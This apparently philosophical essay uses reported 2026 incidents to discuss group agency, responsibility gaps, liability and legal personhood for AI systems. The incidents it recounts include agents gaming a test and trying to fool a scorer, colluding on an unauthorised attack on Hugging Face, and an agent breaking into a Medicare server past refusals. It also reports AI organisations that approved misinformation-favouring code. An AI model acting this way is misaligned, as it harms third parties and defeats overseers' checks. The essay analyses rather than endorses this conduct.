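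This is good evidence that a change in instructions can make a set of language models much more integrated, though it is weaker evidence of group agency. Two chess players respond closely to each other, and their game has patterns that neither player's moves would reveal alone, but the two players don't form an agent with its own goal.

Groups can also have biases that don't show up when researchers test one model at a time. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had populations of 24 to 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents picked a name from a list and scored if their names matched. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a population. The populations still settled on a shared name. Some names became the shared name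 far more often than others, even when agents with no record of earlier rounds picked them equally often.

Such a bias might come from how agents respond to failure. Suppose agents start by choosing Q and M equally often. After a mismatch, an agent that said M switches 60% of the time, while one that said Q switches 50% of the time. Q becomes slightly more common each round until almost everyone uses it. A test of first choices would not reveal the cause, which lies in dispositions that individual agents show only once they have some history. The population as a whole does not want to say Q or act to bring it about. Similarly, English speakers have changed their vowels over the centuries without forming an agent that wanted new vowels.

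### Teams that behave worse than their members

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied AI organisations, in which several agents with different roles communicate and work towards a common goal. These groups are much more like firms than a population that settles on a name, which has no roles or common project. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations. Each comparison used the same model for both, so any difference had to come from how the work was organised.

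Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy. Its agents had jobs such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and emailed each other until a communications director wrote a proposal for the client. The researchers based the tasks on cases in which ten American federal agencies had penalised companies. In one task, a bank wants to make more money from its loans and points out that poorer households and some minority communities pay the most in fees. The mortgage lender Countrywide had paid $335 million to settle claims of lending discrimination.

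A panel of seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate a discussion among colleagues.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' proposals were better for business than those of single agents, but their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on average. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earned very high ethics scores. When the researchers removed all refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On a task about selling painkillers, for example, single agents averaged 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

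In an example from the bank task, a single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed finding customers in postcodes where households earned under $45,000 and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

The other two tasks went to a software team with a project manager and several programmers. One was to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them. The other was to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The researchers had given false articles higher view counts on average, so the aims conflicted. In both tasks, the score came from running the finished program, so it didn't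 depend on an AI grader's judgment.

In one pair of runs on the news task, 20% of the single agent's recommendations were misinformation, compared with 88% of the organisation's. The organisation's articles had 4.1 million views, and the single agent's had 2.7 million. One agent in the organisation had written documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another had written code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false.

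### Why the gap appeared, and where it didn't

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found several likely causes. An agent that was only forecasting revenue often ignored the ethics of the whole plan, while an agent working alone had to consider everything. Agents that raised concerns often got no answer. If an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Agents were also helpful to each other, so one that disliked another agent's suggestion would add a caveat and leave the suggestion in.

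The researchers also sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with between 3 and 16 agents and hierarchical, flat or other structures. Structure made little difference. The instructions to individual agents mattered more, and ethics scores fell as the researchers replaced ordinary agents with ones told to ignore ethics.

Shen and colleagues state that simple remedies based on review by other agents failed to close the gap, though they give no figures. In the software team, for example, programmers already had to approve each other's work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. In one run, a programmer who had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's evaluation script that favoured misinformation, and didn't mention the conflict.

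The gap varied a great deal between the five models.

| Model | Ethics gap between single agents and organisations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Large in the consultancy, smaller but clear in both software tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Similarly large in the consultancy |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost gone in the consultancy and the sepsis task, but not in the news task |
| GPT-4.1 | None in the consultancy, where both scored low |
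| GPT-5-mini | None in the consultancy, where agents often failed to send emails in the right format |

On scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the consultancy gap fell from 0.48 with Opus 4.1 to 0.05 with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later. This drop makes the gap look more like a weakness of particular models than a general feature of groups. The researchers suspect that extra safety training on tasks involving email helped, but they haven't confirmed it.

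AI graders might have given single agents credit just for sounding cautious. To check, the researchers had people rate 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without knowing which system had written them, and told them to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so people also rated single agents higher, but by a smaller margin. The raters were paid members of the public, not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal.

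Shen and colleagues make a narrow claim. They designed the tasks to set profit against ethics and measured how well systems keep to a developer's published standard, not whether they are ethical in every sense. They conclude that in some realistic cases a model follows the standard when working alone but not when working in an organisation, so developers should test organisations separately.

That conclusion doesn't depend on whether an AI organisation is an agent, and the experiment gives mixed evidence on that. The news team is a poor candidate because its documentation stated one aim while its code worked towards the opposite, and nothing in the team detected the conflict. In this it resembles a court that accepts all three of its inconsistent majority judgments. The consultancy is a better candidate because it kept working towards the client's goal when some members objected, and it worked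 around members who refused. But each of the other members stopped writing to the objectors because they weren't useful, and nobody decided to exclude them.

### A message board for isolated agents

In the consultancy, people had designed the roles and set the goal. In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents at OpenAI organised itself, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

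OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, in a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, known as a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. On 8 July one of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841, started what became the main message board.

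By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The attack began as a way of cheating on the test. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's own summary (2026), the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the scorer, which would help every agent with an impossible task. Hundreds of agents spent days on this. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the flags would have been enough.

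### How the agents organised themselves

The first messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived and named itself PHASEONE[big], partly to avoid confusion with the founder. (The brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI withheld.) The founder gave it a dossier of the research so far, and it became the founder's designated successor.

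PHASEONE[big] thought that the other agents were duplicating too much work, and that it should delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many of those agents divided the work and passed it on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The agents also developed conventions for sharing equipment, such as marking who owned something or posting HOLD, STOP or VETO. These didn't always work, and some disputes turned into open conflict.

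Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. For example, an agent might volunteer to shut down its own target so that the others could learn how the system responded, and lose any chance of completing its task. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One recruiter pressed an agent to honour its commitment, saying that the experiment could save hundreds of others.

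One of the board's projects was to look for clues about the scorer in private data at Hugging Face. Early on 11 July an agent found a promising way in. After another agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds left their other projects to join. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were inclined to help their peers. At least one refused because it had concluded that the activity was malicious.

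The numbers are estimates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they used AI agents that they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. OpenAI also set the period they could examine.

### Was the board an agent?

On a deflationary reading, only the individual agents on the board acted. Many of them ran on the same model and had similar tasks, so they would tend to react alike even without coordination, just as a thousand copies of a program can all crash on the same date. This probably explains some of the rush to join the attack, but it doesn't explain why agents did different jobs that fitted together, took assignments from each other or repeated a colleague's result before others relied on it.

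It was therefore at least joint action. The board was also a group agent if it had beliefs and goals of its own and acted on them.

The board had something like a belief about the scorer. The belief was in its messages and dossiers, where newcomers picked it up, and it guided days of work. We need this false belief to explain why the agents kept working when they already had the flags. But individual agents held it too, so we can explain the work without attributing the belief to the board. The workers' firm was different because it acted on a judgment none of its workers shared. The board also seems to have had no general procedure for settling what it believed, and a message counted only if other agents found it convincing.

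The group's goal is similarly ambiguous. Each agent with an impossible task was trying to get a passing score, and a general method would have worked for all of them. Each may have cooperated only to get its own score, just as people who dig a well together may each want water only for their own family.

The agents that risked their own runs are better evidence that the group itself had a goal, but many of them had little to lose. Agents used "poisoned" for those that had already seen the flag and so expected the scorer to disqualify them. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it would lose no score by taking part. A single mind running the whole board would also have used its least valuable members for dangerous experiments, so this pattern fits both readings.

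The test from Jørgensen and colleagues suggests looking instead for a case where the two readings predict different behavior. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing its own task, and it could do an experiment that would end its run but raise the chances of 700 others by one percentage point each. On average, the experiment would lose half a success and gain seven. The agent would do it if the board behaved like one agent that wanted as many successes as possible, but would refuse if the board consisted of agents that each cared mainly about their own score. An agent that liked helping its peers might also agree, so its choice wouldn't be conclusive unless agents made such sacrifices because the board had decided on them.

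PHASEONE[big] sent only about a tenth of the assignments, so the group was not simply carrying out one agent's instructions. Another agent soon became an important coordinator of the attack. This handover from the founder is a little like what happens in a company, where a position continues after the person holding it leaves. But activity fell sharply after 12 July, when all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified stopped running. An established firm would have replaced its managers. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

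The board as a whole was probably a very large joint action that had begun to take on the structure of a group agent. It had roles, delegation, shared records and some rules, but we don't yet have good evidence that it had views or goals distinct from those of its members. The teams that PHASEONE[big] organised came closer to being group agents, because they divided up a plan and kept to it for days. The best evidence that the board was an agent in its own right would be members obeying a VETO they thought mistaken because they accepted that the board had decided.

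## Who is responsible for what these agents do

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. If human contractors had done the same, we would have blamed them. Few people think we can blame the agents the same way, and it isn't obvious that anyone at OpenAI deserves all the blame the contractors would have received. Philosophers call such a shortfall a responsibility gap.

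List takes his definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap occurs when all of these are true:

- A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an agent can act, but we don't treat it as responsible for what it does.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The clause about a human being excludes pure accidents. If a child runs out from behind a van, even a careful driver may hit her without being to blame, so an equally careful driverless car that hits her leaves no gap. Himmelreich accepts that the definition covers some harms caused by animals. A dog that breaks a sound lead and bites a postman leaves a gap, though few people find it troubling, so a gap can exist without anybody having to fill it.

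### The ferry that sailed with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have checked them had left for the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The company's captains had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers had refused.

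The official inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. However, under English law at the time, the company was guilty only if someone senior enough to count as its controlling mind was personally guilty, and nobody that senior was.

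If one person had owned the ferry, refused to buy the light, skipped the check and slept through the departure, that person would plainly have been responsible for the 193 deaths. When those faults are divided among many people, each looks small compared with the deaths. Philip Pettit uses the case to argue that we should hold the company itself responsible, and List agrees.

The argument's weak point is its claim that nobody else was fully responsible. The failed trial in 1990 is better evidence of what English law was then than of who deserved blame, and the managers who refused the light arguably deserved far more blame than they got. Still, those managers didn't cause the crewman to oversleep, and the ship was dangerous because of how all the faults combined. Parliament later changed the law to deal with cases like this. Since 2008, a British company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter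 if a gross failure in how it organised its work caused a death and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure, even if no individual manager is guilty of a crime.

### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create their own responsibility gap. In the passage List quotes, he reasons that the maker of such a machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do after it has learned from experience, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for what it does. He concludes that society must either stop using these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept the gap.

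List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. Consider a firm whose driverless taxis make ten million trips a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone. The firm can't predict which trips will go wrong, but it should expect about ten injuries a year, and the chance of a year with none is less than 1 in 20,000. It knows it will hurt people, and it has to justify running the service anyway.

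A robotaxi company may not be to blame for the injuries its cars cause if they are much safer than human drivers and it has taken every reasonable precaution. Most of these injuries may leave no responsibility gap, since a careful human driver would have been blameless for them too. A gap remains only where the car did something we would blame a person for, such as driving off without checking whether anybody was underneath. Matthias's argument therefore covers fewer cases than it seems to, because it applies only when the machine's conduct would be culpable in a person and the people behind the machine were careful. An AI agent that invents a reviewer to deceive a stranger easily meets the first condition, but it is usually harder to tell whether its developers and testers met the second.

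### What the people behind an agent answer for

List holds that people are responsible for an action by a group agent or an AI system only to the extent that they played certain roles in that action.

| Role | In an organisation | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | A manager or official who knowingly and willingly carries out the act | An operator who does so |
| Authorising | A director, owner, shareholder or regulator | An owner, provider or regulator |
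| Designing | A founder, or whoever framed the organisation's rules | A manufacturer, software designer or policy maker |

Helping to cause an act isn't enough to enact it in this sense. A clerk who mails a letter with no way of knowing it is fraudulent contributes to the fraud but doesn't enact it.

According to List, the responsibility people bear in these roles may not match what we would assign to one person who had done everything. A ferry company, for example, might decide whether to sail as the workers' firm did, by voting on each premise. Its ship sails only if the managers find that the hull is sound, the crew is rested and the weather is safe. If each of three managers doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the ship sails. If it sinks, it does so though no manager wanted it to sail and each may have voted honestly on good evidence.

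One might object that blame isn't a fixed quantity that people divide between them, since two people who plan a murder together are each fully responsible for it. But List can make his point without adding up people's blame, because in some cases the worst thing any individual did is much less serious than what the organisation or the machine did.

His point shows a gap in responsibility only when the people in all the roles took reasonable care, or when their failures were minor compared with the result. If the three managers knew that their procedure could send out a ship none of them trusted, they share the blame for adopting it. If they learned the result before the ship left, they could have stopped it.

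### Fit to be held responsible

A gap by itself is no reason to blame whatever is nearest to it. As List points out, a hurricane may do huge damage for which humans bear little responsibility, and it doesn't follow that the hurricane bears it. He proposes three conditions for an entity to be fit to be held responsible:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
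- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control required to choose between its options.

Suppose a salesman at an engineering firm proposes paying an official a "consultancy fee" to win a contract. The firm shows moral agency if its compliance department can recognise the fee as a bribe and that finding stops the payment. The firm has the knowledge it needs only if the department sees the contract before anyone signs it, and it has control only if the board can walk away from the deal. If the department only writes reports afterwards, the firm has moral opinions, but they don't affect what it does.

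List wrote in 2021 that first-generation AI systems did not come close to meeting these conditions. Current AI agents are closer, especially in making moral judgments. During the attack on Hugging Face, many agents recognised that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway. That alone doesn't prove they lacked moral agency, because we also blame people who do things they know to be wrong. Moral agency depends on whether an agent is able to act on its own judgment.

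Researchers could test whether agents respond to moral reasons by giving many agents the same task, adding a moral reason against it worded in different ways, and checking whether the agents' conduct depends on the reason or its wording. If a refusal disappears when somebody rephrases the request, it looks more like a reaction to particular words than a response to a reason.

Responsibility also depends on what an agent knows. We don't blame a pilot who crashes what he takes to be a flight simulator, and AISI couldn't establish when, if ever, its agents believed they were acting on real people. There is better evidence that the agents could control their actions, since most agents on similar tasks stayed within bounds. A firm with a working compliance department is still a much stronger candidate for responsibility than any of these agents, mainly because we know its moral judgments can stop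 it from acting.

### A licence for high-stakes decisions

List wants regulators to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong, to stop people from delegating a risky decision and then claiming that "the algorithm did it". A powerful organisation in a high-stakes setting would be licensed to operate only if it had structures that made it fit to be held responsible. An autonomous AI system in such a setting would need either evidence that it was itself fit to be held responsible or an arrangement that transferred full responsibility to its legal representatives. In either case, money or insurance would have to be available to compensate victims.

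He describes two ways to build a system that could qualify. Engineers can program moral rules into it, which makes its conduct easier to check in advance, but nobody knows how to write down morality completely. Or they can train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but is harder to verify. He also supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal states much as a flight recorder does.

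Where nobody can build a responsible system, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. This gives companies a reason to be careful, and courts don't have to define carelessness. If the ten injuries in the taxi example cost $1 million each, strict liability adds $1 to the cost of every trip. A device that prevents half of them saves the firm 50 cents a trip, so the firm will buy it if it costs 30 cents a trip.

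A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, criticizes both halves of the proposal. It calls the demand for moral AI too onerous, because a program that diagnoses illness more accurately than doctors can save lives without being a moral agent, and regulators can monitor its performance and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. This is convincing about the program, but it doesn't refute List, because he would allow a hospital to use it if someone accepted liability.

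The objection to transferring liability is therefore more important. List grants that we shouldn't hold a hurricane responsible just to fill a gap in responsibility. But if everyone behind an AI system was careful, making one of them fully liable seems to be just a way to fill that gap, and the harm could be far greater than in familiar strict liability cases such as spoiled food. Members of a corporate board control the company and have agreed to answer for it. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, nobody has that kind of control and has agreed to answer for a medical tool that keeps changing after its sale. If we make the developer pay as companies normally do, we are applying corporate law and need no special principle for AI.

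The reply is right that a gap can't justify liability on its own. But making operators pay doesn't require blaming them, and there are independent reasons to do it. They profit from the system, decide how much to spend on safety and can buy insurance. One of List's referees suggested vicarious liability as a model, which makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. A self-employed plumber has to pay if his apprentice floods a kitchen, however well he trained her. The plumber isn't a group agent, so this principle doesn't depend on corporate law. On this view, fairness about benefits and risks justifies making operators pay, and the responsibility gap only helps to explain why we need to.

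*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* favors no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without making anyone liable. New Zealand has run a scheme of this kind for most accidental injuries since 1974. That scheme is a good counterexample to the claim that every high-stakes system needs a moral machine or a liable person. How well such insurance would work for medical AI depends on who pays the premiums. If taxpayers do, a careless developer pays no more than a careful one. If developers pay premiums that rise with their record of harm, the scheme is much like strict liability.

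### Can a company or a machine deserve blame?

Liability for damages doesn't require blame, but List also holds that corporations can truly deserve blame and that AI systems might one day. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Thompson, who thinks that blame aims to make wrongdoers feel guilt. Thompson grants that a company can believe it broke a rule and can apologize, but we also want wrongdoers to care about the people they hurt. He argues that a group can't do this because its attitudes can only be about propositions, such as "we broke the safety rules", and never about persons. He doesn't base this argument on companies' lack of consciousness, since that would beg the question against functionalists.

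It isn't clear why a functionalist should accept that. If a company kept track of an injured worker's recovery and gave up profit to help him for his own sake, without hope of publicity, its conduct would serve much of the function of caring. Thompson could reply that this is still only the outward form of caring. The dispute is then about whether caring requires feeling, which is very close to the question about consciousness he wanted to avoid.

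Piovarchy gives a different answer. He imagines ACME Co., a company that poisons a village's water. Its founders gave it rules that prevent it from considering any reason to protect the environment at the expense of profit. List's conditions seem to excuse ACME because it couldn't have judged or chosen otherwise, which would mean that worse design gives a company a stronger excuse. On the attributionist theory that Piovarchy defends, an agent is blameworthy if its act expresses an objectionable judgment about what matters, even if it couldn't have avoided the wrong. ACME's act expresses such a judgment because ACME understands that the poison will hurt people but doesn't treat this as a reason to stop.

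The natural alternative is to blame the founders who wrote the rules. Piovarchy replies that the villagers are angry about the poisoned water, not only about what somebody put in a company's constitution years before. Critics will say it is unfair to blame anything for what it couldn't help. That objection has less force for a company, which can't suffer, than for a human being, though a fine will still hurt the company's shareholders and staff.

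Attributionism would also make it easier to blame AI, because an agent that recognises someone's refusal but doesn't treat it as a reason to stop might express an objectionable judgment even if it could not have judged better. This would apply only if the system really weighs reasons, which is a large part of what sceptics about AI agency deny.

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that robots and collective agents are responsible for what they do. In a 2019 article they argue that even a robot with every capacity of a moral agent would have the wrong history to be responsible. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on how an agent got its values. In one of Mele's examples, psychologists secretly brainwash a relaxed philosopher, Beth, until she has the values of a workaholic colleague. Beth then acts on those values as her colleague does, but they aren't her own in the way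 the colleague's are. Hakli and Mäkelä think engineers give a robot its values in roughly the way the psychologists gave Beth hers.

Beth, however, had values before the psychologists replaced them, and a newly trained system has none to replace. It seems more like a child, who doesn't choose her first values either. But a child can gradually question her upbringing, while a developer may train a system so that it can't question its goals. If this inability is what excuses robots, the argument wouldn't apply to a system that could revise its values in response to reasons, or to a company whose members can rewrite its founding rules.

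### When people blame the machine

In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) is more worried about the consequences of blaming machines too soon. Erskine, a scholar of international relations, accepts that states and other organisations can be moral agents, but holds that today's AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. She calls the mistake of assuming that a machine can already bear duties misplaced responsibility. For example, an officer might rely on a targeting system to prevent an unlawful strike, and so stop thinking of restraint as his own duty.

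Despite their differences, neither List nor Erskine would blame a system that can't make moral judgments. Erskine's warning applies mainly to the regulator in List's scheme. If the regulator certified a system as a moral agent too easily, its owners would have an official excuse for what it did.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how readily people blame AI. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated the blame of the user and of the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

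| What happened in the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The fall in the user's blame is reasonable, since only the first user ordered a crime. The high scores for the AI fit Erskine's worry better, because participants blamed it heavily although nothing in the study's design established that it was a moral agent. But blaming the AI didn't always excuse the humans. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and lowered their ratings of the user's causal role, but not the AI's. Participants were also judging a short story, and officials who gain from blaming a machine might behave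 worse.

### The agent that opened Medicare's files

In June 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models had to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using documents that the Australian government released in November. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June.

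According to OpenAI's later email to the Australian government, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

A human researcher who read private government files by getting around repeated refusals would be responsible for it. The agent probably isn't fit to be held responsible, partly because it may have taken a server's refusal as a technical obstacle rather than a prohibition. Whether there is a responsibility gap therefore depends on whether OpenAI is responsible. Nobody there seems to have knowingly carried out the break-in, but people at the company designed the agent, removed or omitted its safeguards, and authorised a test on the live internet. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted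 in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thinks the company could easily have prevented the attack, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

OpenAI can say in its defence that the break-in happened before the Hugging Face attack, so it had less warning of what its agents might do. That excuse gets weaker with every incident, and it doesn't cover what the company did afterwards, for which it is clearly responsible. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but the company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address for security tips. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents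 by Australian inquiry*.

The break-in is harder to deal with under criminal law. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that offences such as unauthorised access to restricted data require intention or knowledge, and that an AI agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. That inference doesn't hold philosophically, since a cat has no legal personality either and can still intend to catch a mouse. But a court can't convict the AI agent whatever it intended, so prosecutors would have to prove that a person or company had the required intention or knowledge.

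Australia's criminal code partly treats companies as agents in their own right. Prosecutors can prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. They must still show that an employee, officer or agent of the company committed the act. Software probably isn't an "agent" in the legal sense, so a human would have to have committed it.

No prosecution has followed. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the summary, the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the matter.

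On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator with power to penalise AI companies that breach safety duties or are slow to report incidents. The government will also consider a new offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Such an offence doesn't require proof of a guilty mind, because it punishes the company's own lack of care and doesn't treat the break-in as the company's act. The government intends to bring AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

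Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law applies to any person or company that developed, modified or used the system, so it covers both the designing and the enacting roles.

AB 316 doesn't create strict liability, however. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, other people's share of the fault and whether the harm was foreseeable. They can therefore use Matthias's point about unpredictable machines to argue that it wasn't. If a court accepts that argument and the developer took reasonable care, the victim may get nothing, whereas they would have been compensated under strict liability or no-fault insurance.

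## Legal personhood, rights and moral status

When an AI system harms someone and nobody behind it was careless, one way to compensate the victim is to make the system itself pay. It would need money of its own, and courts would have to hear claims against it, so the law would have to treat it as a legal person, as it does a company. Lawyers have never agreed on why companies should be legal persons, and their theories imply different answers for AI.

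### What sort of person a corporation is

In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature tried to take over Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter. When the trustees' case reached the US Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Marshall described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". On this theory a corporation has only the powers the state gives it. The college still won, because Marshall held that its charter was a contract that the state couldn't rewrite. A state can therefore create a legal person on terms that it can't easily change later.

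On the theory that the law creates legal persons, a legislature can make almost anything a person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) gives the examples of a river in New Zealand and temples in India. A legislature could do the same for an AI system, whether or not the system is an agent, but the theory gives no reason to do so.

Other lawyers see a corporation as an aggregate of people who have agreed to act as one for convenience. On this view, "the company owns the factory" is shorthand for a complicated set of arrangements among its members, and the company's rights are really theirs. An AI system has no members whose rights it could carry. Its owner has rights, but she can exercise them without the system becoming a legal person.

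Realists think a corporation is a real entity with its own interests, which the law recognises rather than invents. The theory of group agents supports this view, and French even called the corporation a moral person. If a firm deserves recognition because it acts on its own beliefs and goals, an AI agent that does the same seems to deserve it too. But agency alone has not been enough to win legal personhood in court. In the 2010s New York courts refused to treat two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, as legal persons. As Chesterman reports, the judges accepted that the animals were intelligent but reasoned that rights go with duties. Critics replied that babies are persons even though they have no duties.

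The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that courts usually decide cases without agreeing on what a legal person is, and that lawyers had used each theory of legal personhood to defend opposite conclusions.

### The right to spend on elections

In 2008 Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to offer cable viewers a film attacking Hillary Clinton while she was running for president. Federal law barred corporations and trade unions from spending their own funds on broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that ban by five votes to four. Corporations still can't give money directly to federal candidates, but they can spend as much as they like on independent campaigning for or against those candidates.

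The majority adopted the aggregate theory, calling corporations associations of citizens, and added that silencing them would deprive voters of information. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, drew on Marshall's view of corporations as artificial beings and argued that legislatures could restrict corporations in ways they couldn't restrict people. The aggregate theory fits a small club better than a listed company, because many of the company's investors hold shares through pension funds and don't know which shares those funds own.

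The argument that voters have a right to hear corporate speech doesn't depend on what a corporation is, so lawyers can also use it for AI. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

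About half the states had similar bans for their own elections, and the *Citizens United* ruling made those unenforceable too. In a 2016 article, the economists Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared states that lost a ban with states that never had one, and estimated that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points. This is good evidence that the new right to spend changed who held office, though unions gained the same right and the estimate doesn't measure how much any one company gained. The growth in outside spending on federal elections is weaker evidence, because much of that money came from rich individuals.

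A company can gain influence from this right without spending anything, since a legislator who knows the company could pay for a campaign against her has a reason to listen to it. Because the right is constitutional, Congress can't withdraw it with an ordinary law.

### Rights for the sake of others

When considering corporate and AI rights, List asks what justifies them. A non-derivative right protects its holder because the holder matters in itself, as a child does. A derivative right exists because it serves something else. A university, for example, has the right to hire staff, own buildings and sign contracts because it needs to do these things to teach, and teaching benefits people.

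He argues that we should give companies and AI systems rights, including legal personhood, only where this promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves, meaning human beings and perhaps other animals. In 2021 he suspected that AI systems failed this test because their autonomy was so limited, but he thought later ones might pass.

Applied to *Citizens United*, the test asks whether voters gain more from hearing corporations than they lose from corporations' influence over politicians. People on each side would still disagree, but they would look for the same kind of evidence. The test is much easier to apply before a right exists, because a company with a right to campaign can campaign to keep it, and a court may stop a legislature from repealing it. Lawmakers who wanted to try out a right for AI systems would do better to create it by ordinary statute, with an expiry date.

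### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore a legal status for robots. The most sophisticated might become "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. Supporters said insurers could then cover each robot individually. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea.

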